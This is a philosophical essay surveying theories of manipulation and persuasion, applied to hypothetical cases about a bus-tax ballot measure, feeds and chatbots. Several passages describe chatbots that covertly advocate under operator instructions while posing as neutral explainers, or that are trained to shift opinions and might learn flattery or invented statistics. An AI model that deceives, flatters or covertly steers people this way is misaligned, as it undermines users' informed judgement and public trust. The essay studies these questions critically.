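Klenk also objects that, on this view, a victim could end the manipulation just by finding out about it. Suppose a car salesman tries to play on a customer's pride and she sees through him. The view implies that she has not been manipulated, even though he did what he would have done to someone more gullible. Klenk thinks that whether an act is manipulation should depend on the person doing it, and that the theory wrongly suggests that victims have a duty to catch their manipulators. Calling the salesman's practice manipulative meets much of this objection, because people can then condemn him whether or not he succeeds. It doesn't help with Marianne's case, because the people provoking her are not hiding what they do.

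People also fail to notice plenty of influence that does them no harm. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists in an operation. The patient may be unaware of what the nurse does, but the nurse isn't trying to hide it, so this isn't manipulation if manipulation requires an intention to hide. That requirement also helps with the case of dressing up for a job interview, which employers expect and can allow for. The case of the friends who shared the articles about calories is harder, because they did mean to hide their plan, and many people would call that tact. Susser and colleagues can call it manipulation that was perhaps justified, but then the word is a much milder criticism than usual. Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence, which is only sometimes hidden.

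### Hiding the intention

Another response keeps the idea of concealment but applies it to the manipulator's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions. Radim Belohrad argues that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from his real ones. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator use methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them.

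This works well for Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who poses as Othello's friend while plotting to destroy him. It also describes case 2 better than hidden influence does. The voter asked the chatbot about the tax because she wanted its answer to affect what she believed, but she was mistaken about the answer's purpose. Some guilt trips fit as well. A father who says he is only worried about his daughter's safety may really want to keep her at home.

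But the nagging teenager plainly wants a phone, and adolescents who press a friend to smoke plainly want him to smoke. Whitfield could say that they might still deny it. But according to the encyclopedia, nagging does not seem to need deniability, either to work or to count as manipulation. So the revised view describes secretive cases more accurately but still does not account for open ones such as nagging.

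### Does disclosure end the manipulation?

Suppose the platform in case 4 puts a notice above the feed saying that its owner supports the bus measure and that posts in favour of it rank higher. If manipulation has to be hidden, anyone who reads and understands the notice is no longer being manipulated. The feed becomes something like a newspaper with a known editorial line. A chatbot that began its answer by disclosing its operator's instruction would be more like a campaign leaflet, which people know how to interpret.

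The voter would learn far less from many notices. A label such as "personalised for you" would not mention the owner, and even a statement that the platform adjusts the ranking of posts about local issues would leave out which posts it favours and why.

Cass Sunstein rejects hiddenness as the test of manipulation because he doubts that anyone can say how much a notice has to reveal. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues say no, because smokers already understand roughly why the pictures are there. It would be different if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings to get people to drink instead of smoke. A notice therefore has to correct any false assumption that people are relying on. The voter in case 4 assumes that nobody is tilting her feed towards one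 side, so a notice has to correct that assumption.

It also matters where the notice appears. If the platform displays it plainly and she ignores it, nobody is hiding anything, as with the nurse. Someone probably is hiding something if the platform buries the notice in the terms of service. But she may stop thinking about even a clear notice. Jongepier and Klenk use the term "engaged opacity" for cases where a person would say, if asked, that an app is steering her, but does not think of it while she scrolls.

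Knowing about an influence does not always stop it, as Marianne found. After reading the notice in case 4, the voter still cannot see the posts that the ranking hid, so she can only guess what a balanced feed would have led her to think. She can look elsewhere, which is an improvement. But the owner could keep much of his power over opinion and, by this definition, no longer be manipulating anybody. Klenk worries that governments that accept the theory will teach the public to spot manipulation instead of restraining the manipulators. But Susser and colleagues themselves call for limits on digital surveillance and for holding the companies to account.

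### What experiments would have to show

To find out whether concealment matters in practice, researchers would have to keep the message the same and vary only what people know about it. They could give three groups identical arguments for the bus measure, telling one group who ordered the arguments and why, giving another a neutral explanation, and telling the third nothing. If the informed group changed its mind less than the uninformed one, secrecy was responsible for part of the effect, whereas equal changes would mean the effect came from the arguments. Researchers would also have to check that people had noticed and understood the disclosure, and could reveal the mechanism, author and aim separately to see which of them matters.

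Studies comparing hidden and open persuasion have to be large. Suppose hidden persuasion raises support by 3 percentage points and open persuasion by 1.5. On an evenly split question, researchers would need roughly 17,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If a study of a few hundred people found no difference, that would be very weak evidence that none exists.

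A more direct test of the claim about authorship would be to tell the uninformed group the truth afterwards and ask again. It would be hard to describe people as puppets if they kept their opinion and still thought the reasons for it were good. If they dropped it, that would show that the secrecy mattered to them. *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so only evidence of this kind could show that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. Susser and colleagues could answer that secretly steering people wrongs them, whatever they think when they find out. No experiment could refute that, but their warning that hidden influence can sway elections depends on how many votes it changes.

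## The view that manipulation is a careless or faulty use of reasons

A teenager can nag for a phone, and a father can guilt-trip his daughter into giving up a holiday, without hiding anything. Philosophers who still want to call this manipulation often say that the problem is what it does to the other person's reasons. In some theories based on this idea, the fault is in the target's state of mind. In others, it is in how the manipulator chose his methods. The two kinds of theory lead to different conclusions about whether a feed full of true posts is manipulative.

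### Tricks, bad reasons and mistakes

Robert Noggle proposed an early version of this view in 1996. He held that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice at hand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these ideals. Iago gives Othello a false belief and unjustified jealousy. The father tries to make his daughter feel guiltier than the trip warrants, so on this view he is manipulating her even if she sees what he is doing.

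But people disagree about how much guilt is too much. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) explains that Noggle doubted there is an objective standard for how angry or worried someone ought to be, and thought manipulators often don't know their targets' own standards. He therefore used the manipulator's standards, which makes manipulation resemble lying, since a liar says what he himself believes to be false. On this view, a father who sincerely thought the trip deserved that much guilt would not be manipulating anyone.

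Claudia Mills held that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Anne Barnhill kept most of Noggle's account but added that the target must fall short in a way that typically, or in the circumstances probably, goes against the target's interests. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which the influence must actually make the target's thinking worse, whatever the manipulator believes.

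Nagging is still a problem for these accounts. Jongepier and Klenk point out that pressure often gives people a good reason to give in, so it need not involve any faulty belief or feeling. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle therefore widens the definition to any influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. One such mistake is acting against your own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. Parents who buy the phone while still thinking it unwise make this mistake. Parents who decide that a quiet weekend is worth the money seem to make no mistake, though the teenager nagged them just as hard.

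Moti Gorin looks instead at the method of influence. He thinks manipulators deliberately use methods that don't track reasons, even if their targets reason well. In his example, a politician learns that her voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election, but she doesn't care about it and chose the arguments only because they would work. Gorin thinks she manipulated her voters, although this would not be manipulation under Noggle's 1996 account because they hold true beliefs for good reasons.

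Massimo Renzo's 2025 account falls between these views. His manipulator needs the target to be able to reason, and uses that ability against her. Othello, for example, weighs the evidence that Iago has planted and reasons his way to doing what Iago wants. Renzo requires the manipulator to intend the target's reasoning to fail. The failure may lead her to do something she has no good reason to do, or to do the right thing for the wrong reason.

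### A feed full of true posts

Suppose that every post the owner boosts in case 4 is accurate. The buses really would shorten journeys and help people who cannot drive. The posts that drop out of sight, about how the tax would fall hardest on poor households, are accurate too. The voter reads thirty posts about the benefits of the buses and none about the burden on poor households.

The verdict may depend on what the owner believes. A convinced owner thinks the objections are trivial and that anyone thinking clearly would focus on the benefits. A cynical owner has shares in a bus company and thinks the tax is a bad deal for most people, including this voter.

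On Noggle's 1996 account the cynical owner is manipulating her, because he draws her attention away from facts that he himself considers important. The convinced owner is moving her attention to where he thinks it belongs, so he is not. Mills and Renzo would probably divide the two owners in the same way, since the convinced owner neither offers reasons that he thinks are bad nor intends the voter to go wrong. (Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standard counts.)

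On Gorin's view, both owners are probably manipulating her. The engineers raise the score of every supportive post, whether its argument is good or bad, so the ranking does not track reasons even if the owner happens to be right about buses.

Applying Noggle's 2025 definition requires looking at the voter. If she takes her feed for a fair sample of the arguments, she has made a mistake, and the boost works partly through that mistake. If she assumes that every feed is slanted and looks up the other side, she may have made none. Hanna's standard also depends on her, but it requires her thinking to be worse than it would otherwise have been, so we have to decide what to compare it with. If her feed used to contain nothing about the measure, thirty true posts about buses could leave her better informed than before, though worse informed than thirty balanced ones would have. Theories of coercion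 need a baseline for much the same reason.

The owner might answer that a ranking has to put something at the top, so he has only replaced one slant with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply to this kind of defence. Passengers on a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes.

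### When nobody intended it

No owner is choosing a side in case 3. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us* (2024), Pepp and colleagues imagine a similar but more alarming example. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to find videos and advertisements that interest people, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows American users far-right videos that call for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others find them repulsive, but both groups keep watching. Many people would call this manipulation if the engineer had planned it, but the engineer did not foresee it.

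Chatbots raise the same problem. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), AI systems can learn manipulative behaviour without their designers intending it, and developers often train them to imitate human data. A lot of human writing is meant to sell something or to win an argument by any means.

One answer is that manipulation requires intent, so these are not cases of manipulation. This fits how people talk. Jongepier and Klenk cite the philosopher Marcia Baron's point that it would be strange for someone to apologise for manipulating you and add that he hadn't realised he was doing it. But the intention may not have to be conscious. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan does not consciously want them to feel guilty, but she is plausibly trying to make them feel that way. It is much harder to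 find an unconscious motive like this in a scoring formula.

The opposite answer, that manipulation needs no intention at all, is far too broad. Pepp and colleagues give the example of Daniel, three months sober, who sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with. He is suddenly desperate for a drink. The stranger has affected him without engaging his judgment, but hasn't manipulated him.

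Their solution is to count an influence that bypasses people's judgment as manipulative only if its tendency to do so helps explain why it is there. The stranger's face has nothing to do with Daniel's weakness for drink, but the insurrection videos are on the screen partly because such videos keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as manipulation in a looser sense, alongside Sven Nyholm's suggestion that technology exerts "manipulation-like" influence. In Cardiff University's piece, Pepp and colleagues deny that they are speaking loosely when they call the algorithm itself the manipulator. Since blaming an algorithm is not useful, they want companies to take precautions before releasing one. Nyholm's wording avoids a dispute about what software can intend, but leaves open whether anyone has done wrong.

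Baron's work suggests another answer, which still involves a human being. She argues that a manipulator may simply want someone to do something and be reckless about how he gets them to do it. The encyclopedia considers extending a similar idea to designers who take too little care over how their systems influence people. What a designer knew would then matter. The imaginary engineer may have had no warning, but the people who run a platform have less excuse if they have read the research showing that engagement ranking picks political posts users don't prefer, and they leave the ranking unchanged.

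### Klenk's test

Michael Klenk makes indifference the mark of manipulation. On the definition Klenk gave in 2021, someone manipulates if he:

- aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method; and
- disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A rough test for manipulation is whether the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it had shown the other person no reasons. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares manipulation with bullshit as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes it. Unlike a liar, who wants people to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Similarly, a manipulator uses whatever works and need not want anyone to reason badly.

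This view was originally about people with aims. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) drops the word "careless" because it suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. He also extends the view to software by looking at a system's function. The function of YouTube's "watch next" system is to keep people watching, and whether a video gives the viewer any reason to watch it plays no part in the choice. The system's recommendations therefore count as manipulative whatever the engineers intended.

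This theory's result for Case 3 depends on what the feed is supposed to have manipulated the voter into doing. The feed's function is to get her to scroll and reply, whether or not she has reason to. So on Klenk's account it manipulates her into scrolling, but not into supporting a bus tax. Her change of mind is a by-product, much as weight gain is a by-product of crisps designed to be hard to stop eating. The test that Pepp and colleagues propose gives the same result, since the posts are there because they draw replies, not because they change people's minds.

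The two effects could merge, however. If people who come to support the measure start replying to more posts about it, a system that learns from those replies might gradually favour whatever converts people. The slant would then exist partly because it changes minds, and Klenk could call that manipulation of belief. Researchers would have to study what the system had learned to find out whether this was happening, because they could not tell from the engineers' plans.

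Klenk also distinguishes being manipulated from manipulating. He argues that someone's behaviour or state of mind is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Even a true belief can be manipulated in this sense. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello could still complain about how he came to believe it. The voter in case 3 could make a similar complaint only if the platform wrongs people by ranking political posts to get replies, which depends on what platforms owe their users.

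### A chatbot trained only to change minds

A chatbot can have the function that the feed in case 3 lacks. For example, a developer could ask people for their opinion of the bus measure before and after a conversation, and train the model only to make the shift towards "yes" as large as possible. Training might teach the model to flatter people or invent statistics, or to give well-supported arguments if those work best, and only experiments can show which happens.

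In the most favourable outcome, the chatbot makes only true claims and sound arguments. It then closely resembles Gorin's politician. Mills would find no bad reasons in the conversation. But on Klenk's account the chatbot is still manipulative, because the training would have produced flattery if flattery had scored higher.

This may seem unfair to the chatbot. The voter can examine and reject any of its arguments, which is what rational persuasion requires, and a poor motive for using a sound argument does not make it unsound. But she has been lucky. If the facts had favoured the other side, or if she had been easier to frighten than to convince, the same training could have led to a very different conversation, and she has no way to tell the two apart.

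Both points can be right if manipulating someone is separate from that person being manipulated. The developer can be criticised for building something that would use bad reasons whenever they worked better, even though the voter, who heard some good arguments, has much less to complain about.

Klenk suspected in 2021 that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most machines could not understand causes, let alone what makes something a reason. That is harder to maintain about current chatbots, which can explain why one argument for a tax is better than another. A developer who accepted Klenk's theory could train a chatbot for this, for example by scoring it on whether people can state the best points on both sides after using it. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), Klenk stresses that responsible development depends on choosing the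 right concept of manipulation. For example, a developer who thinks that manipulation has to be hidden could add a notice about the chatbot's influence and leave its training unchanged.

### Which reasons count, and who decides?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that accounts based on tracking reasons need to specify which reasons they mean, since reasons can be moral or self-interested, and objective or relative to what someone believes. Suppose the voter drives everywhere but her elderly neighbour cannot drive. She has a selfish reason to vote against the tax and a moral reason to vote for it. A post about the neighbour draws her attention from the selfish reason to the moral one. Supporters of the tax would say the post corrected a mistake, while opponents might say it caused one.

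If the influencer's own standards decide what counts as manipulation, a fanatic's influence may not qualify. Werner imagines a man called Egon who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal condition whenever they serve his interests. Egon lies, flatters and bullies, but he never moves anyone away from what he considers ideal, so on Noggle's 1996 account he can never manipulate anybody. A more realistic case is a partisan who sincerely believes that voters ought to be terrified of the other party. On Noggle's account, this partisan could fill a feed with frightening posts without manipulating anyone.

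An objective standard would catch them, but somebody has to apply it. A regulator who ruled that a feed gave too much weight to the benefits of buses would be taking a side on the ballot measure. People also readily assume that anyone who disagrees with them has been tricked. The writer Sarah Skwire suggests that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller do this in their book on manipulative marketing, calling sales practices manipulative because they consider the resulting purchases irrational. In an election, each side could likewise claim that the other side's voters were manipulated.

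The voter's own standards may be the best ones for judging manipulation in politics. Noggle rejected this option because a manipulator may not know his target's standards, but a platform has years of data on its users and could ask them. Researchers could show the voter what the ranking left out and ask whether any of it would have mattered to her. However, some people only want to hear from their own side, and a feed that misled them might be ideal by their own standards.

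Klenk's test avoids part of this dispute. We can find out that the engineers in case 4 boosted every supportive post regardless of its argument without deciding whether the buses are worth the money. Their instructions would be good evidence. But Klenk accepts that he still has to explain what it takes to reveal a reason. The explanation cannot exclude everything emotional, since a frightening photograph of a crash may show a driver an excellent reason to slow down.

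### Does too much count as manipulation?

By Klenk's test, a campaign that tests ten slogans and prints whichever wins the most votes is manipulating people, unless it also cares whether the slogan gives them a reason. Many shops also count as manipulative by this test. Klenk accepts this, but replies that manipulation is not always wrong. Parents often get small children to do things without showing them the reasons, and he suspects this is usually permissible.

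The reply is consistent, but it makes the word "manipulation" much less useful as a criticism. If the word covers slogans and bedtime, someone who calls a feed manipulative has not yet said what is wrong with it. Allen Wood would not mind, because he thinks words like "manipulation" should pick out facts that people can then use in a moral argument. But Klenk himself says that a key problem for his theory is the risk of classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

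One way to limit the problem is to hold AI-generated content to stricter standards than people ordinarily have to meet. Tarsney argues for this in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, partly because language models could deceive and manipulate on an unprecedented scale. A society might then tolerate slogan-testing but object to a chatbot that a developer had trained in a similar way. There is some sense in this, because journalists and opponents can scrutinize a public slogan but not what a chatbot tells each voter in private.

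### Verdict on the five cases

Case 1 is not manipulation on any of these accounts, provided the chatbot does what she asked. She wanted the arguments for the measure, and its answer sets them out. If it invented a statistic to strengthen them, Noggle could object to the false belief.

Case 2 is probably manipulation. The operator relies on the voter mistaking advocacy for explanation, which fits the 2025 mistake account, and he seems to have chosen his method because it works on people who are not expecting an argument. He might object that he believes every word and only wants to show her good reasons. Noggle's 1996 account partly supports this defence, but the operator could have shown her the same reasons openly.

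On most of these accounts, the system in Case 3 does not manipulate her political views unless it has learned to favour posts because they change minds. Klenk, and Pepp and colleagues, can still say that it manipulates her into spending more time on the platform. A theory based on recklessness would also require evidence that the designers ignored a risk they should have noticed.

Case 4 is manipulation if the owner is cynical. If he sincerely believes that the objections don't matter, it is not manipulation on Noggle's 1996 account, but Gorin and Klenk would look at how he selected the posts and probably conclude that it is.

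In case 5, the platform gives the voter a reason to post without tricking her, and she fully understands that reason. Klenk allowed in 2021 that coercion might be one form of manipulation, but Jongepier and Klenk later distinguished the two on the ground that a threat works only if its target recognises it as a reason.

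## The view that algorithmic influence is ordinary persuasion

Klenk's definition implies that a campaign manipulates people when it prints whichever slogan tests best. If that is right, a lot of democratic politics is manipulation. Some people take this as a sign that it is a mistake to look for a special fault in feeds and chatbots. On their view, most of what software does to political belief is the same kind of persuasion that people have always practised through canvassing, leaflets and newspapers. They accept that it may be dishonest or unwelcome, but they don't think using an algorithm adds a new kind of wrong.

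People had the same argument about advertising. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the consumer to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one moment and chamber pots the next. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertisements very seldom manipulate anyone, and Michael Phillips argued in 1997, from a large body of evidence, that critics vastly overestimate how much power advertisements have. Sophie Gibert has argued more recently that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, never simply because it is manipulation. If Gibert is correct, critics of a feed should say which right it infringes instead of arguing about whether to call it manipulation. That will be hard if some clearly shabby treatment infringes no identifiable right.

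### Claims that people can inspect and reject

The most direct defence is that chatbots and posts mostly make claims, which people can check. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, holds that persuasion leaves people free to check claims, while manipulation deceives them. In the experiments Simon reviews, chatbots changed more minds when they included more facts, while tailoring the message to each person added little. Simon also thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. The voter in case 1 chose to open the chatbot and can close it whenever she likes.

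Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, gives a reason to expect even very capable AI to persuade honestly, because the easiest way to convince people that something is in their interests is to find something that really is and show them true evidence. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to swap into assignments they valued more. Many of them disliked and distrusted him, but they gained from the deals and he gained influence. An AI could search for such deals on a far larger scale.

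A ballot measure fits this model less well. Johnson could look for a different deal for each senator, but the bus campaign wants a yes from everyone, including people who would pay the tax and never benefit from a bus. The campaign has no true evidence that the measure serves those people's interests, so it has the least incentive to be honest with them. Binder also concedes that honest deals can be dangerous. Each person may gain from dealing with a powerful AI while wishing the AI had less power, and one person's refusal would do almost nothing to stop it.

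One person can wrong another even by giving him true and relevant reasons. *Wrongful rational persuasion online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) starts from a strict account of rational persuasion. One person rationally persuades another if she changes his mind only by giving him reasons, he changes it because of those reasons, and she intends all of this. Threats, bribes and false claims do not count. In the paper's example, Daphne knows that a shop is unexpectedly closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window says so, and that none of its customers has mentioned a closure. All of this is true and is evidence that the shop is open, but she has used it to give him a false belief. A chatbot could do the same to a voter by telling her that the council's last three transport projects opened on time, when its operator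 knows that the current one is already two years late.

Politicians can also mislead people by choosing who hears which honest argument. Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, imagines a candidate called Peter who never lies and has good evidence for every argument he uses. His online campaign shows each voter only the arguments likely to convince that voter. Mitchell compares this to telling a driver that the station is at the end of the next road without mentioning that the road is one-way. The driver relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that people in a conversation should be as informative as its purpose requires. Peter cannot blame a lack of space, because his advertisements appear repeatedly and could have covered more of his views in the same space.

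This argument works only if voters think they have seen nearly all of Peter's case, and few people think that about a campaign advertisement. Claudia Mills found it acceptable for a politician to talk about jobs in a town hit by recession and save gay rights for a different rally, since nobody can cover everything. Mitchell and Douglas answer that he leaves subjects out because they would lose him votes. That is a fair criticism, but his audience can probably guess that he does this. The voter in case 2 has no reason to suspect omissions, because she asked for an explanation and thinks she is getting one.

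Mitchell and Douglas add that some persuaders are not entitled to try to persuade. In their example, a woman is deciding whether to end a pregnancy and wants to think it over alone. Her feed's algorithm detects this and shows her an internet celebrity's well-argued videos about which choice is better. The objection is weaker against political posts, because a ballot measure concerns every voter and strangers are entitled to argue about it.

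Calling an influence "rational persuasion" does not guarantee that it is acceptable, and may not even rule out manipulation. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, describes a historian who claims to be setting out the plain facts but picks only those that flatter his hero. McKenna thinks the historian may be using rational persuasion and is clearly being manipulative. The usual division of influence into persuasion, manipulation and coercion does not allow for both at once. A one-sided feed of true posts may also be both.

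### Every feed has to put something first

Another defence is that no platform can avoid ranking posts, because no feed can show everything at once, so an objection to ranking as such applies to every feed. A chronological feed favours people who post often and posts made just before the user logs in. A random feed would favour whichever side posted more. People who defend nudges, small changes in how someone presents a choice, make a similar point. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate, and if she gives both, she has to say one first.

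This is a good answer to people who think ranking is wrong in itself, but it does not excuse every ranking. The owner in case 4 is like the job candidate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example who uses a crowded subway car as cover for shoving someone.

Case 3 is less like a shove, since nobody at the platform is trying to pass the measure. But the platform still ranks posts for its own purpose, which is to keep people reacting. It resembles a passenger in a full carriage who keeps turning round with a large rucksack on his back. He isn't aiming at anyone, and people would have bumped into each other anyway, but he could have taken the rucksack off. How much he is to blame depends on how hard he hits people and how easily he could have avoided it. Similarly, even though a platform has to show posts in some order, its blame depends on how far its ranking moves opinion and whether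 a different ranking would do less damage.

Platforms can also let users choose how content is ranked. A platform that offers several rankings and explains them clearly can point out that the voter picked hers. If it offers only one, it has made that choice for her and has more to justify.

### Manipulation is common and leaves people their choice

A defender could even grant that some of this influence is manipulation but deny that it matters much. The philosopher Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate people has little to do with their autonomy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes her argument, a manipulator does not take away his target's ability to choose, and usually depends on it. Her second point is that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since a lot of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which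 may be impossible to cultivate without some manipulation. The voter in cases 2, 3 and 4 likewise makes up her own mind and casts her own vote.

Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation is not inherently bad and often works as a "lubricant" of social frictions. He thinks it seems bad because the most extreme examples are bad. On his account, soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means to ease a conversation is manipulation. A chatbot that praised a nervous voter's question before explaining a tax would be doing something similar, and few people would want to stop it.

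But someone can keep her power to choose and still lose some control over what her choice achieves. Suppose a false post leads the voter to believe that a bus route will pass her elderly neighbour's house, and she supports the measure so that the neighbour can get to the hospital. She reasons well and votes freely, but the route will not help her neighbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that false beliefs like this one can reduce a person's autonomy, and that pressure can do so too, even when it is too weak to be coercion. Someone who votes yes only to stop a friend's nagging has made a choice, but it does not reflect her view of the measure.

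The comparison with romance is also flawed because people who flirt usually know roughly what the other person is doing and are happy for it to continue, while the voter in case 2 has not agreed to anything similar. Defenders have a stronger case if every post in her feed is true and nobody is pressuring her.

Neither Buss's argument nor Cohen's does much to defend the operator in case 2. Buss explains why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong. Mitchell and Douglas cite Buss for the complaint that a manipulator treats the other person as "a character in his plot" rather than as an equal. The operator can do that to the voter even if she remains autonomous. Cohen thinks manipulation comes in degrees, and the secret instruction has two of the features that make an influence more manipulative, because it hides how the influence works and departs from what people expect in the situation.

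### Calling voters manipulated can insult them

Sarah Skwire criticized Akerlof and Shiller's book on marketing for showing "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer". A party that says a feed tricked the winner's supporters shows them similar contempt and avoids answering their reasons. Officials who believe this have an excuse to remove the posts that convinced those supporters, and a government could silence its critics by calling their arguments manipulation. The danger is greatest when the only evidence of manipulation is that people reached the "wrong" conclusion.

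Critics of feeds can avoid this by asking how people were persuaded rather than what they now believe. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) offers such a test. In its example, Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob and deliberately leaves out some true facts about fetal development because she thinks they would lead him to the wrong conclusion. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and says it fails a "sunlight test", because it would not work if Bob understood and agreed to what she was doing. A critic can apply the test without settling the ethics of abortion. The critic also finds fault with Anna rather than Bob, and so shows no contempt for him.

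On Breakey's account, leaving things out is not rational manipulation if the audience has a compelling reason to expect it. Jurors know that court rules keep some evidence from them. People expect politicians and salespeople to argue for their own side, and a speaker with two minutes may reasonably use them for her best points. These exceptions cover most campaigning, including most political posts in a feed, but they would not cover a chatbot that poses as an explainer while arguing for one side.

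The test is not perfectly neutral. Breakey lets a scientist leave out pseudo-science because nobody could expect a scientist to bring it up, but someone still has to decide what counts as pseudo-science. A government could also apply the test only to platforms that favour the opposition. But officials who check what an operator told its chatbot and what it told users need to make far fewer political judgements than officials who rule on whether voters chose wisely.

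### The five cases as persuasion

Case 1 is plainly persuasion. Case 2 is the hardest for this view because the operator presents advocacy as explanation, and by Simon's own definition, influence that works by deception is manipulation. A defender can still argue that the chatbot makes no moral difference, since a campaigner who posed as a neutral tax adviser would do the same wrong.

In case 3, the people who wrote the posts are persuading the voter in the ordinary way, and the platform is like a newsagent who puts the best-selling papers at the front. Defenders of the view disagree about case 4. Those who stress that people can check claims for themselves will compare the platform's owner to the owner of a partisan newspaper. Those who accept Breakey's test will object that the newspaper's readers know its politics, while the platform's users don't know that its owner is taking a side.

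Case 5 is not persuasion at all, because the platform relies on a threat.

### What would count against this view

The defence relies on people being able to judge what they read. In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, Deller (2026) expects AI to become far more persuasive than any human without becoming reliably truthful. Deller compares arguments to diamonds. Testing how well a stone conducts heat was a good way to identify a diamond until the 1990s, when manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, which also passes the test. Similarly, persuasiveness could stop being a sign that an argument is good.

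McKenna (2026), in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, replies that moissanite ruined the test because there was so much of it. AI could therefore do the same damage without superhuman skill, by producing so many competent arguments on every side of a question that nobody could examine them all. Intellectuals have always written persuasive arguments for conclusions that cannot all be true, but they write slowly. If McKenna is right, each message could pass as ordinary persuasion even if there were too many for people to judge any of them properly.

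Researchers could test this by giving people two, twenty or two hundred arguments about the bus measure and planting errors in some of them. If readers caught most of the errors among two arguments but very few among two hundred, their freedom to inspect and reject claims would be of little use in a crowded feed. People may struggle even with a few claims. Mitchell and Douglas cite an experiment in which Sander van der Linden and colleagues told participants that 97 per cent of climate experts accept human-caused climate change, and also showed them a petition against the idea with 31,000 signatures, supposedly from scientists. The petition was much weaker evidence, but it cancelled out the effect of the 97 per cent figure on what participants thought most scientists believed.

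Evidence that chatbots persuade people just as well with invented facts as with true ones would also count against this view, because it would suggest that listeners were not rejecting the false claims. Simon's point about attention can be tested too. If people are hard to reach in ordinary life, a slanted chatbot should change their views much less there than it changes the views of paid participants in a study. If it changed their views just as much while they were looking up a bus timetable, defenders of the view could no longer argue that inattention protects people. A large effect would not prove manipulation, though, because good arguments also change minds.

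## Propaganda and unaccountable power over public opinion

If every voter in a town reads thirty true posts in favour of a bus tax, each may have little to complain about, and someone who thinks of feeds as ordinary persuasion will conclude that nothing has gone wrong. Theorists of propaganda would first examine the whole campaign, including who organised it and what impression the posts give together. Some political philosophers object even before anyone has run a campaign, because they think no private company should have that much influence over a public that never agreed to it.

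### From preaching to public relations

"Propaganda" was once a neutral word. Pope Gregory XV introduced it in 1622 for a body to spread the Catholic faith, and Spanish speakers can still call ordinary election advertising *propaganda electoral*. In English it became an accusation during the twentieth century, after governments learned to reach whole populations through film and radio.

In the 1920s, the journalist Walter Lippmann wrote that citizens know most of politics at second hand, and that propagandists move them with symbols that bring their feelings together without standing for any definite idea. Edward Bernays, who helped found the public relations industry, wrote in the same decade that a large democracy could not run smoothly unless somebody organised public opinion. Both assumed that propaganda comes from people in power.

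In *Understanding Propaganda*, Ross (2002) objects that definitions of this kind leave out revolutionaries. She also doubts that propaganda always works on the emotions, and quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that a clever man can find a clever argument for almost any position. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, tobacco companies attacked the evidence on smoking and cancer with arguments that looked scientific. Chatbots can likewise make a one-sided case in a calm tone.

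The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought it was a mistake to focus on beliefs at all. Hyska (2023), in *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda*, quotes his view that modern propaganda aims "to provoke action" rather than to change ideas. Ellul also described propaganda that nobody plans, as when film-makers and advertisers who take a way of life for granted spread it to millions of people.

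Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky compared American press reports of atrocities from roughly the mid-1960s to the 1980s and found more coverage of, and more sympathy for, the victims of America's enemies than the victims of America and its allies. Editors did this without government orders. They needed advertisers and good relations with official sources, and those pressures pushed most of them toward the same coverage. Hyska uses this research to argue that a system can produce propaganda even if no individual in it intends to.

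### Defective messages

Ross's own account, which she calls the epistemic merit model, has four conditions. A message is propaganda if:

- it is epistemically defective, which means that it is false or inappropriate, or that it leads people to other beliefs in a misleading or unwarranted way;
- somebody uses it to persuade;
- its target is a socially significant group of people;
- whoever uses it does so on behalf of a political institution, organisation or cause.

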